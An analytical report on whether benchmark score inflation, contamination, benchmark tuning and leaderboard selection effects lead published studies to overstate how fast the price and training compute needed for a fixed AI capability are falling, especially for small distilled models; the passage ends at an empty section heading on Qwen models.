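# Do benchmarks overstate the gains of distilled small models, and the fall in the cost of AI capability?

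## How the falling cost of AI capability is measured, and how a benchmark can distort it

The cost of an AI capability is the price, training compute or model size needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It has fallen fast since 2023. Small models, many of them trained on the outputs of larger ones, now match test scores that only the most expensive models reached a year or so earlier. Researchers use these matches to estimate how fast the cost is falling, and published estimates range from a factor of about 3 to several hundred a year. These estimates assume that two models with the same score can do the same work. If small models do better on the tests than on other tasks, the cost is falling more slowly than estimated.

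Forecasters use these rates directly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency as an input to its forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, want the rate to predict when models will become cheap enough to compete with human labour and who will be able to afford the best ones. Policymakers are concerned with how long only a few firms will be able to afford a dangerous capability. Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, uses "catch-up" for the process that ends this period, in which later models reach the same capability as an earlier one with fewer resources. Organisations also rely on the same scores when they choose models by benchmark rank, as Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA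 or Luck?*.

Errors in the estimated rate at which costs fall compound over time. Suppose a model with a given capability costs $10 million to train today. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it will be $100,000 in two years. If it falls 32-fold a year, it will be about $10,000, which far more people could afford.

### Benchmarks, distillation and inflation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, recurs in work on cost trends. Any benchmark separates models only within a certain range of capability, so a cost trend needs models from that range. Epoch AI, explaining its method for combining many benchmarks into one scale, describes an S-shaped curve in which a bad model and a terrible one both score at the floor, two excellent models both score near 100%, and the score rises in proportion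 to capability only in between.

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. It helps weaker models catch up faster, because a model that has reached a given level of capability can produce good training data for models that have not. Distillation is a legitimate method, and a student may learn many general skills from it. But the developer chooses which tasks the teacher's outputs cover, and can choose tasks that resemble a benchmark. This choice matters more if, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests, better data rather than new algorithms accounts for most of the recent gains in training efficiency.

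Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. For example, if the training data includes a web page with a competition mathematics problem from a benchmark and its solution, the model may recall the answer without solving the problem. In soft contamination, the training data contains a reworded version of the question, or one with different names and numbers. The literature review in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites evidence that filters for matching text miss paraphrases, and that benchmark material also enters training data through datasets derived from benchmarks. Some developers therefore search more widely. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates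 and a judgement of meaning, because reuse or close paraphrase makes it hard to tell a gain in capability from memorisation.

Two other practices can raise scores without any leaked questions. Training on the test task means training a model on questions of the same kind and format as the benchmark's, such as thousands of other competition problems with whole-number answers. Benchmark climbing means choosing data, training methods or model versions because they raise scores on particular benchmarks. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best mathematics score is benchmark climbing, even if no version was trained on leaked questions.

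Practice of this sort can also teach a model real mathematics, so "inflation" here means only the part of a score that does not carry over to equivalent tasks the developer could not prepare for. If a model scores 60% on the published problems and 52% on new problems of the same difficulty, its published score is inflated by eight percentage points.

### From scores to a yearly rate

Epoch AI computed one of the best-known price trends in three steps. First, its analysts chose a benchmark score, usually one that had been a record when a notable model set it. Second, they went through the models that reached that score in order of release and kept each one that was cheaper than all the earlier ones. Third, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price against release date. The slope of that line gives a constant yearly rate, such as "ten times cheaper each year". They reported a rate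 only when at least four models remained after the second step.

The second step left six models for the original GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond. Prices are per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), averaged over input and output.

| Release | Model | GPQA Diamond | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
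| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls by a factor of about 40 a year. Comparing only the first and last rows gives a factor of about 27. The two differ because most of the drop came in the spring of 2024, and the fitted line also gives weight to the points in the middle. With only six points, one can change the result a lot, and in an unexpected direction. Removing Phi 4 raises the rate of decline to a factor of about 75 a year, because the record then ends in May 2024 and the fit no longer includes the seven months in which the price barely moved.

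Phi 4 is also the kind of small model this report is about. It has about 15 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with the 1.8 trillion that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4. It is the last and cheapest point on 9 of the 21 lines in the price data, so how well those lines measure the fall in the cost of capability depends a good deal on whether Phi 4 does as well on other work as its scores suggest.

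Other estimates use the same method with training compute instead of price. Gundlach and colleagues also use a variant that doesn't fix a score and instead fits all scores at once, with time and price as the explanatory variables. Their main analysis keeps only models on the Pareto frontier, which in their sample means models for which no earlier model was both cheaper and higher-scoring. A buyer who cares only about price and that one benchmark would choose from this group.

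### What inflation does to the slope

The variant with time and price makes it easy to see where inflation enters. Suppose that a model's true score, the one it would get on equivalent tasks nobody could prepare for, rises by g points a year at constant cost, and that a developer who spends ten times as much gains k points. Now add inflation that grows by b points a year and is c points larger in a model ten times cheaper. Leaving aside a constant, the measured score is

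score = (g + b) · t + (k − c) · log₁₀(cost)

where t is time in years. The sign before c is negative because a cheaper model has a lower log₁₀(cost) and, by assumption, more inflation. To find the trend, hold the score constant and ask how fast cost has to fall as t grows. The answer, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, is

measured fall = (g + b) / (k − c)

while the true fall is g / k.

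If g and k are both 20, the true fall is one order of magnitude, or tenfold, a year. The table shows how modest amounts of inflation change the measured fall.

| b (growth in inflation per year) | c (extra inflation when ten times cheaper) | Orders of magnitude per year | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 10 times |
| 4 | 0 | 24/20 = 1.20 | about 16 times |
| 0 | 4 | 20/16 = 1.25 | about 18 times |
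| 4 | 4 | 24/16 = 1.50 | about 32 times |

In this example, twenty points correspond to a factor of ten in cost, so even four points on a hundred-point scale correspond to a factor of 1.6. The smaller k is, the larger the cost factor for each point. On a benchmark where ten times the money buys only ten points, four points correspond to a factor of 2.5.

Inflation that is equal in all models and constant over time does not affect the result. If every model scores eight points too high, then a model with a measured 50% has a true 42%, and so does every model that matches it. The trend line describes a lower level of capability than its label indicates, but its slope is right. So evidence that benchmark scores are inflated does not by itself show that cost trends are exaggerated. Inflation would also have to grow over time or be larger in cheap models. If it were larger in expensive models,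 the trend could understate progress. With c at minus 4 and no growth in inflation, the measured fall would be 20/24 of an order of magnitude per year, or a factor of about 7 per year.

The formula treats the S-curve as a straight line, which is reasonable only in the middle of the curve. Gundlach and colleagues convert scores to a logit scale, which straightens the curve. For models on the Pareto frontier for GPQA Diamond, they estimate a coefficient of 0.68 for time and 0.57 for the logarithm of price, and the two variables account for 88% of the variation in scores. These coefficients are empirical counterparts of the two brackets in the formula, in different units. When price is left out, the time coefficient rises to 1.30, because much of the apparent progress came from models that cost more to run.

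The good fit is not evidence against inflation, though, because inflation that grows steadily fits a straight line just as well as real progress does. A regression on benchmark scores estimates only g + b and k − c, and no amount of data from the same benchmark can separate the terms in either one. That requires results from another test that the developers could not prepare for.

There are reasons to expect b to be positive. In its analysis of prices, Epoch AI warns that developers may use knowledge of a benchmark to guide training, and that this seems to have become more common since 2024. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, likewise objected to Scher's estimate on the grounds that later models are more likely to be "benchmaxxed", or tuned to the tests. He also named contamination, which builds up as benchmarks age, but thought it was probably a small factor. Scher accepted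 both as important limitations. Neither Shah nor Epoch AI put a number on b.

There is at least indirect evidence on c. Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card trailed the best models of any size by 6.3 to 7.4 months on two benchmarks and an index of several benchmarks. On LM Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots and vote, the lag was 12.4 months. Epoch AI says that small open models are more likely to be optimised for specific benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this, but it could have other causes, since people vote for style and tone as well as correct answers. The small models' Arena scores were also rising faster than those of frontier models, which would be odd if the small models had only been optimised for benchmarks.

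### Selection at the frontier

The second step of the recipe, keeping only the cheapest model at each score, would distort the measurement even if developers prepared all models equally. A model can be selected because it is efficient, because its developer tuned it heavily for the benchmark, or because it scored well by chance, and the selection does not distinguish these. Among cheap models whose true score is slightly below the threshold, only those that were tuned or lucky reach it. The selected models' scores are therefore inflated more, on average, than those of models in general.

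Luck alone can inflate the top score among cheap models. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA Diamond scores at around 3 points. When it compared 33 of its results with those of the firm Artificial Analysis for the same models, the two differed by 2.9 points on average. If ten equally good cheap models had independent errors of that size, the highest score would be, on average, between four and five points above that model's true level. With a hundred models, the excess would be over seven points. In practice, models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the errors less independent and the excess smaller. A constant excess would cancel in the formula, but the excess grows with the number of small models, and that number has grown. This adds to b even if no developer does anything questionable.

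Xu and colleagues measured this effect, called the winner's curse, at the top of leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the two tied leaders among 173 entries scored 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples of tasks, ranked the models again, and estimated that selection accounts for 0.9 points of that score. That is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess in the top entry's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

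Xu and colleagues also tested the idea more directly by ranking the models on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The top entry's score was off by 2.38 points on average before their correction and by 0.73 after it. Keeping the questions private does not remove the excess, because it comes from sampling noise. Halving it takes four times as many questions. Xu and colleagues studied the highest scorers, not the cheapest models above a threshold, so their figures do not transfer directly to cost trends. The same mechanism still applies, because both procedures select models based on noisy results.

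Cost figures can also be wrong, and underestimates distort the trend more than overestimates. A model whose training compute is underestimated looks more efficient than it is and can set the trend, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops off the frontier and doesn't affect it. In an early version of his analysis, Scher estimated a fall of around 200 times a year, largely because the database he used had wrong compute figures for a couple of models. Overestimates do matter for the first model on a trend line, which is on the frontier however much compute it used. Scher's line for one score starts with Grok 3, and within about a week Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with what he estimates to be much less compute. He notes that algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week.

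Gundlach and colleagues find that prices fell nearly twice as fast among models on the Pareto frontier as in their full sample. They attribute this to many developers optimising for speed or for abilities the benchmark does not test, which keeps their models off a frontier drawn for that benchmark. That is plausible, but the frontier also favours models that scored well through luck or tuning, which would widen the gap too. We cannot tell from the comparison how much each contributes.

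Benchmarks can also understate the ability of old models, because nobody prepared those models for tests written after their release. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks that Scher uses as his measure of capability, gives heavy weight to recent tests and to tasks in which a model uses software tools. Hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023. GPT-4 therefore gets a low score on the index, and a small recent model can match that score while being worse than GPT-4 at the things GPT-4 was built for. Understating old models' scores biases the trend in the same direction as inflating new models' scores, because b measures how the gap between measured and true scores changes over time.

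Scher concedes that judging old models by new standards "does rig the game against them", but doubts that it is worse than judging new models by outdated tests. Whether the practice is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. GPT-4 was weak at operating software, so a buyer who needs a model for that saves money when a cheap one can do it. But the practice gives too early a date for when GPT-4's whole range of abilities became cheap.

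One bias can make the cost of AI capability appear to fall more slowly than it does. Scher notes that people no longer bother to build or test very weak models, so the data contain few recent models with low scores. The data can therefore miss the cheapest way to reach a low score today.

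## The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score

Estimates of how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls range from a factor of about 2 a year to a factor of 900. Three studies account for most of that range. All three combine benchmark scores with companies' published prices for running their models, but they price different things and compare different sets of models.

Estimates of this kind go back at least to November 2024, when Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm a16z looked for the cheapest model that could score 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In 2021 only GPT-3 could do so, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, reached the same score at $0.06 per million tokens. The price had fallen by a factor of 1,000, or an average of tenfold a year.

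### Tokens, benchmark runs and tasks

Epoch AI found that, across six benchmarks, the price per token of models matching an earlier model's score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. The fastest falls all came in the last year of its data, and Epoch AI says it is less clear that those will persist.

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT track the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiply the number of tokens each model used by the price of those tokens, and find that the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) computes one price index per token and another per completed task. The second multiplies the token price by the number of tokens the model needs for a benchmark task.

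| Study | What it prices | Models compared | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | a token | cheapest so far at a fixed score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a full benchmark run | frontier of price and score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | a token | all models with a price and a capability estimate | January 2025 to August 2026 | about 2 times |
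| Zhu | a completed task | the same, where token use is known | 17 months to August 2026 | unclear |

The price of a token and the cost of a task began to diverge when developers released reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The buyer pays for every token in those steps. Suppose an older model charges $1 per million tokens and needs 1,000 tokens for a question, while a newer one charges $0.50 and needs 10,000. The price per token halves, but the cost of an answer rises from a tenth of a cent to half a cent. If the two models have the same score, Epoch AI's method counts the newer one as progress. Under the method of Gundlach and colleagues, the newer model costs five times as much for the same result and does not reach the frontier.

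Reasoning also explains why the best models cost more to use each year even though tokens get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. For example, if token prices fall tenfold but a small gain in score takes a hundred times as many tokens, running the top-scoring model costs ten times as much.

The paper gives two further reasons why its estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. Its data begin in April 2024, so they miss the first year of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. It also covers nearly ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI does.

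Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues (2025) use another unit, the cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. This gives the expected cost of one correct answer, including the cost of failed attempts. Gundlach and colleagues cite their results as a fall by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500 and 3.2 a year on AIME 2024. Both benchmarks consist of competition mathematics problems, so the choice of benchmark changes the rate by a factor of more than seven even when the unit and subject are the same.

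### Zhu's index and its time window

Zhu wants a price index like those that statistical agencies publish, which has to cover the whole market and not only the cheapest models. Zhu first combines 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability estimate for each of 782 models, then regresses the logarithm of price on capability and month. The month terms measure how price changes when capability stays the same. Because the market's premium for capability changes over time, Zhu runs the regression on a moving 13-month window and joins the results into one series.

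Measured this way, the price of a token slightly more than halved each year between January 2025 and August 2026. Its natural logarithm fell by 0.73 a year, where a fall of 0.69 is a halving. With windows of 7, 13 and 25 months, the rate ranges from 0.41 to 0.77, which means the price fell by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.1 each year. These are list prices. Discounts grew over the period, so the prices buyers actually paid probably fell faster.

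Zhu also follows individual models over their lifetimes, as agencies do for software, and finds that prices fall by only 0.10 log points a year. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model much. Almost all of the saving comes from new models that do better at the old price or as well at a lower one, and the only evidence of this is their benchmark scores. Zhu calculates that 87% of the measured decline depends on using these scores to adjust for quality.

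The per-task result is much weaker, and its direction depends on the length of the window. Token counts per task exist for only 17 months of the data. A 13-month window uses up the first twelve and leaves five monthly price movements, fewer than Zhu's rule requires. In those five months, the price per task fell faster than the price per token. With the 7-month window that the rule gives, the price per token fell by 0.51 log points a year, while the price per task rose by 0.47. The 95% interval for the per-task figure runs from a fall of 0.45 to a rise of 1.39, so it includes no change.

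That interval is also consistent with a continued fall in the buyer's price per task, although Zhu writes in the abstract that the price "stopped falling". The difference between the two rates is slightly better supported, at 0.98 log points with an interval of 0.02 to 1.95. It implies that token use per task, at constant capability, grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year. But the interval excludes zero under only one of the three methods Zhu used to compute it.

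### The MIT regression

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the yearly fall with the equation

log(price of a run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

where t is time in years. The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)). β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of price among models with the same score. With base-ten logarithms, a β₂ of −0.7 is a fall of about 5 times a year.

The researchers took token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis and kept the lowest price that any provider charged for each model. Token counts and scores came from Epoch AI. For GPQA Diamond this gave 138 observations of 93 models, because a model whose price changes appears more than once. They left out models offered for free and price increases, which they attribute mostly to cheap providers dropping old models. Leaving out the increases makes the estimated fall in price faster, though it affects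 only some models.

| Benchmark | Models | Yearly fall | 90% interval | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Pareto frontier | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| | Pareto frontier, open-weight | 4.6 | 2.2 to 9.6 | 35 |
| | all | 3.8 | 2.1 to 6.8 | 135 |
| | all open-weight | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.4 | 72 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | Pareto frontier | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| | Pareto frontier, open-weight | 4.7 | 1.9 to 11.3 | 30 |
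| | all | 7.0 | 3.7 to 13.2 | 109 |
| | all open-weight | 2.7 | 1.4 to 5.2 | 55 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Pareto frontier | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |
| | all | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.9 | 21 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the interval for the annual price change at the frontier runs from a rise of roughly 50% to a 32-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues say the data are consistent with no progress. This is their least certain estimate, but it matters most to a buyer of programming labour because SWE-bench Verified is the only one of their benchmarks that resembles paid work.

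The 5.3 figure for GPQA Diamond depends on which variable is the outcome of the regression. When the score is the outcome, the same 53 observations give coefficients of 0.68 for time and 0.57 for price. The published results are consistent only if price in this version is on a base-10 log scale, in which case 0.68/0.57 implies that the price falls by 1.19 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 16.

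The estimates differ because least-squares regression assumes all the scatter is in the outcome. When price is the outcome and the benchmark score is the control, the score is a noisy measure of quality, so controlling for it removes too little of the price difference between better and worse models. Newer models tend to be better, so the remaining difference hides some of the fall in price. When the score is the outcome, price is the noisy control and the error goes in the other direction. If both variables are noisy, the fall in the price of a fixed score is between 5 and 16 times a year. The estimate of 5 could therefore be too low for the price of a fixed score, but still too high for the price of capability if cheap models' scores are inflated.

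### Frontier models and all the others

Over the same 20 months, open-weight models on the GPQA Diamond frontier became 4.6 times cheaper per year, while open-weight models in general became only 1.2 times cheaper per year. The interval around the second estimate includes a price increase. A buyer who always switched to the best offer therefore saved a lot, but one who picked an open model at random may have saved nothing.

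The gap could arise because many developers pursue other goals, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, or because models tuned to the test are more likely to reach the frontier. Part of the gap would appear even if neither were true. Suppose that technology stands still and that prices at a given score vary around a typical value, with a standard deviation of a factor of 3. The cheapest of ten such models will cost, on average, about a fifth of the typical price. If the first model has a typical price, the lowest price on record will therefore fall about fivefold by the tenth, purely because there are more models to choose from. Anyone who can use the cheapest model does save this money, but the decline slows as models accumulate, and the next ninety would lower the price only by about another factor of three.

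A new set of science questions, as hard as GPQA Diamond and written after the models' release, would distinguish between the first two explanations. If developers have different goals, frontier models should lose no more points on the new questions than other models do, and the other models should be faster or better at something else. If tuning to GPQA helps models reach the frontier, frontier models should lose more points than equally cheap models off the frontier. Splitting the existing questions in half, as Xu and colleagues did for leaderboards, would be easier but would only remove the effect of luck, because a model tuned to GPQA does well on both halves.

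None of the three studies contains such a test, but Zhu's index does show that the MIT result for ordinary models is not limited to one dataset. The index covers 500 models, including those that were never the cheapest at their level, and it falls by a factor of about 2 a year, well below the frontier rates.

How fast prices fall also depends on the score. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and tracked the cheapest model in each. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. They suggest that distillation or mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token, may be more common among highly capable models. A straight line fits the 40% to 60% band badly because prices there dropped suddenly. The researchers suspect that competition caused this, since open-weight models show no such drop.

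Two other causes could produce the same pattern. The first model to reach a new high score is often expensive, and its developer faces no price competition until a rival matches it, so prices in a newly reached score band start high. Developers would also concentrate their tuning on high scores, because only a high GPQA score was worth aiming for in 2025.

There is some evidence that developers did not tune cheap models heavily for GPQA Diamond. When Gundlach and colleagues cap the cost of a run, the best score on that benchmark plateaus, and it grows more slowly at lower caps. If developers had been tuning their cheapest models ever harder for GPQA, those scores should have kept rising. Scores on the mathematics benchmark did keep rising. A model that cost $0.10 to run reached about the same score as a $1.00 model had three months earlier, a fall in cost nearly as large as the regression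 gives for a full year. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning raised mathematics scores without raising the cost of running the models, but practice on competition problems would produce the same pattern.

### What remains as algorithmic progress

Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much of the fall comes from better software and training. They start with open-weight models on the frontier. Anyone with the hardware can host these models, so competition should keep prices close to running costs, and a price drop is less likely to reflect lower profit margins. They then remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which they put at 30% a year. This reduces the annual fall in price from 4.6 times to 3.2 times on GPQA Diamond (4.6 × 0.7), and from 4.7 times to 3.3 times on the mathematics benchmark (4.7 × 0.7). The widely quoted figure of 3 times a year comes from these estimates.

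The hardware adjustment is less certain than it looks. The analysis they cite found, according to its title, that performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, and dividing by 1.3 would leave a factor of 3.5 on GPQA Diamond. The choice of models matters far more. With all open-weight models included, not only those at the frontier, the factor is 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.7, and 1.9 on mathematics. The evidence for a threefold yearly gain therefore comes from the frontier models, which selection affects most.

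Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with measurements of energy efficiency, which found a gain of 3.1 times with hardware held constant. But that gain covers the two years from 2023 to 2025, so the annual rate is about 1.8 times, which is close to the rate for the lowest score band and well below 3 times a year.

"Algorithmic progress" is the part of the price decline that remains after accounting for hardware and profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues define it broadly, listing better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as examples. The remainder also includes anything else that raises a cheap model's score, such as score inflation. Some of it may reflect costs that have moved from running the model to training it. A developer can train a small model for much longer than the cheapest way to reach its score would require, which raises the one-time training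 cost but makes every later use cheaper. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more training compute cuts running costs by about a factor of ten.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes accepts the threefold yearly fall in running costs and proposes that distillation is its main cause, partly by ruling out the alternatives. He estimates that better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year, leaving aside the Transformer (the network design behind nearly all language models) and the correct choice of its training settings. Engineering work to get more out of particular hardware can bring large gains, but only up to a limit, since no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. Neither could keep up a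 threefold gain every year. He argues that distillation could do so for as long as the largest models keep improving, because each better teacher produces better small students, which then pass scores that used to require a bigger model.

Byrnes describes himself as "not remotely an expert" and does not measure how much distillation contributes. His figure of 30% a year is for training, so it does not directly limit how fast running costs can fall. Mixture-of-experts models may instead explain part of the gain. They make up much of the open-weight frontier at moderate and high cost, although Gundlach and colleagues caution that they are also newer and may be better for other reasons. Still, Byrnes's mechanism fits the large difference between score bands, and the MIT data cannot rule it out.

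If he is right, the fall in price would slow without continued spending on the largest models. Most of the fall would also come from distilled models, so the estimate would be only as reliable as those models' scores.

### Contamination in the three estimates

Neither Epoch AI nor Gundlach and colleagues correct the scores for contamination. Only Zhu tests how much contamination could matter, and finds that it could account for most of the fall in price.

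Zhu's audit concentrates on ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Zhu originally planned to compare models released before each benchmark with models released after it, because only the later ones could have trained on its questions. This was impossible for seven of the ten because benchmarks such as MMLU are older than nearly every model in the data. Zhu instead tested whether models from any release year did better or worse on a benchmark than their overall capability predicted. Nine benchmarks allowed this test, and six of them showed such a difference after an adjustment for scores near the ceiling.

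Removing those six hardly affected the ranking of models. The old and new capability estimates have a correlation of 0.998. But the yearly fall in price shrank from 0.73 log points to about 0.24, or from about half to about a fifth.

The price index depends on how far apart models are in capability, and those distances can change even when the ranking does not. Suppose that the models on sale in 2024 differ from one another by one unit of capability, and that the best model of 2026 is two units better than the best of 2024 at the same price. A buyer in 2026 then gets two more units of capability, for which the market used to charge extra. If the remaining benchmarks put the newer model only one unit ahead, the ranking is unchanged but the implied fall in price is half as large.

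Zhu does not claim that contamination caused the difference. Models from different years differ in many ways besides their exposure to test questions, and any of these differences can cause a benchmark to be flagged. The six benchmarks are also old and account for much of the measured gap between generations, so removing them would change the result even if contamination had not affected any of their scores. The exercise does show that the rate depends heavily on benchmarks whose integrity nobody can now check.

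### The estimate as an input to forecasts

Uncertainty this large carries over into forecasts. Tadepalli, at the research organisation GovAI, models whether AI research could accelerate itself with a fixed amount of computing hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. One condition is that the efficiency of AI models grows at least as fast as research effort has. He estimates efficiency growth as a weighted average of four rates, in log points a year. The MIT figure for frontier open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, 3.22 times or 1.17 log points, gets half the weight. Three estimates based on training compute, 0.99, 0.09 and 0.92, share the other half. The average is 0.92 and research effort grew by 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

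Tadepalli reports that self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations, and that uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. He chose the MIT figure because it measures the cost of running models, which determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support. He also notes the figure's weaknesses, including the small number of open models and the short period.

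With his weights, the ratio drops below 1 if the true MIT figure is less than about 2.9. By the formula for inflated scores, modest tuning of cheap models would be enough to explain the gap between 2.9 and 3.22. With the figure for all open-weight models, 0.85, the ratio would be about 0.3.

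## The training compute and model size needed for a fixed score

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Unlike the price of using a model, it does not depend on hardware, profit margins or the number of tokens the model writes. It is also a more direct guide to how soon an organisation with a modest budget could build its own model of a given capability.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index falls by a factor of 16 to about 60 a year. He had previously assumed a factor of 3, based on a study of the years 2012 to 2023 that covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns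 to predict text.

### The yearly fall at each score

Scher takes compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, with some corrections, and scores from the index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time. For every fifth point on the index, he fits a trend line using Epoch AI's method for prices, with training compute in place of price.

He also runs a leave-one-out test to see whether any single model determines the slopes. He removes one model from a line, works out which models now belong on it, refits it, and repeats this for every model on the line. The last column below gives the lowest and highest resulting rates.

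| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall | With one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16 times | 9 to 22 |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70 | 1.2 to 10 million |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11 | 8 to 13 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 | 8 to 33 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 | 50 to 320 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 | 14 to 26 |
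| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26 | 21 to 9,500 |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16 | 9 to 17,000 |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 | 3,300 to 210,000 |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2 | |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11 | |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6 | |

The median of these twelve rates is 16. The higher figure is Scher's weighted average of the slopes, 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 57. He chose the weights by his own judgement and gave none to the lines for scores of 50 and above. The line for a score of 45 contributes about 30% of the average. Without that line, the average drops to 1.39 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 25.

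Both extremes in the table come from short periods. The line for 45 covers less than seven months, during which the fitted compute fell by a factor of about 300, and the yearly rate assumes that this pace would have continued. The rate of 2 comes from two models released five weeks apart whose compute differed by about 8%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 240 million.

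The twelve lines also share many of their models. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model on the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20, partly because the database has no compute estimate for GPT-3.5, which scores 8.3. The lines for 15, 20 and 25 all end on the same day in July 2025, and those for 30 to 50 on the same day in September. A single very efficient or very well-tuned model can therefore make several lines steeper.

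Scher also repeated the calculation with only the compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident", which gave a median of 13 and a weighted average of 47. Including every estimate, however rough, gave 70 and 55. His overall estimate, which also draws on earlier studies, is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

### The dispute over outliers

Rohin Shah, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected in the comments that the result depended largely on two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. He thought both companies had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor algorithms, so any later model would look efficient by comparison. He proposed one rate for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

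Scher replied that the line for a score of 45 still falls by 3.5 orders of magnitude a year without Grok 3, and that Llama is not the most influential model on the line for 25. He reran the analysis without either model. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. Shah conceded that his claim was wrong, though he thought the drop in the average was large for removing two models.

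While checking the graphs, Shah noticed that EXAONE 4.0 1.2B was also important to the line for a score of 25. This model, from the South Korean company LG, has 1.2 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1-405B, the first model on the line, has 405 billion. "No idea what's going on with that model," Shah wrote. Score inflation would matter most in matches like this one, between a very small recent model and a very large older one, and the index does not measure whether EXAONE is as capable as Llama on other work.

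The leave-one-out test does not settle that question either. It can detect a single outlier, such as one caused by a wrong compute figure. But if developers generally tune small models to the benchmarks, another tuned model takes the place of the one removed, and the slope barely changes.

Scher also did not adjust his estimate for Shah's other objection, that later models are more tuned to benchmarks. Their estimates still ended up close. Shah thought a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score was reasonable or slightly high, and he agreed that a factor of 3 was too low. He still expected the cost of the underlying capability to fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given score.

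### Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

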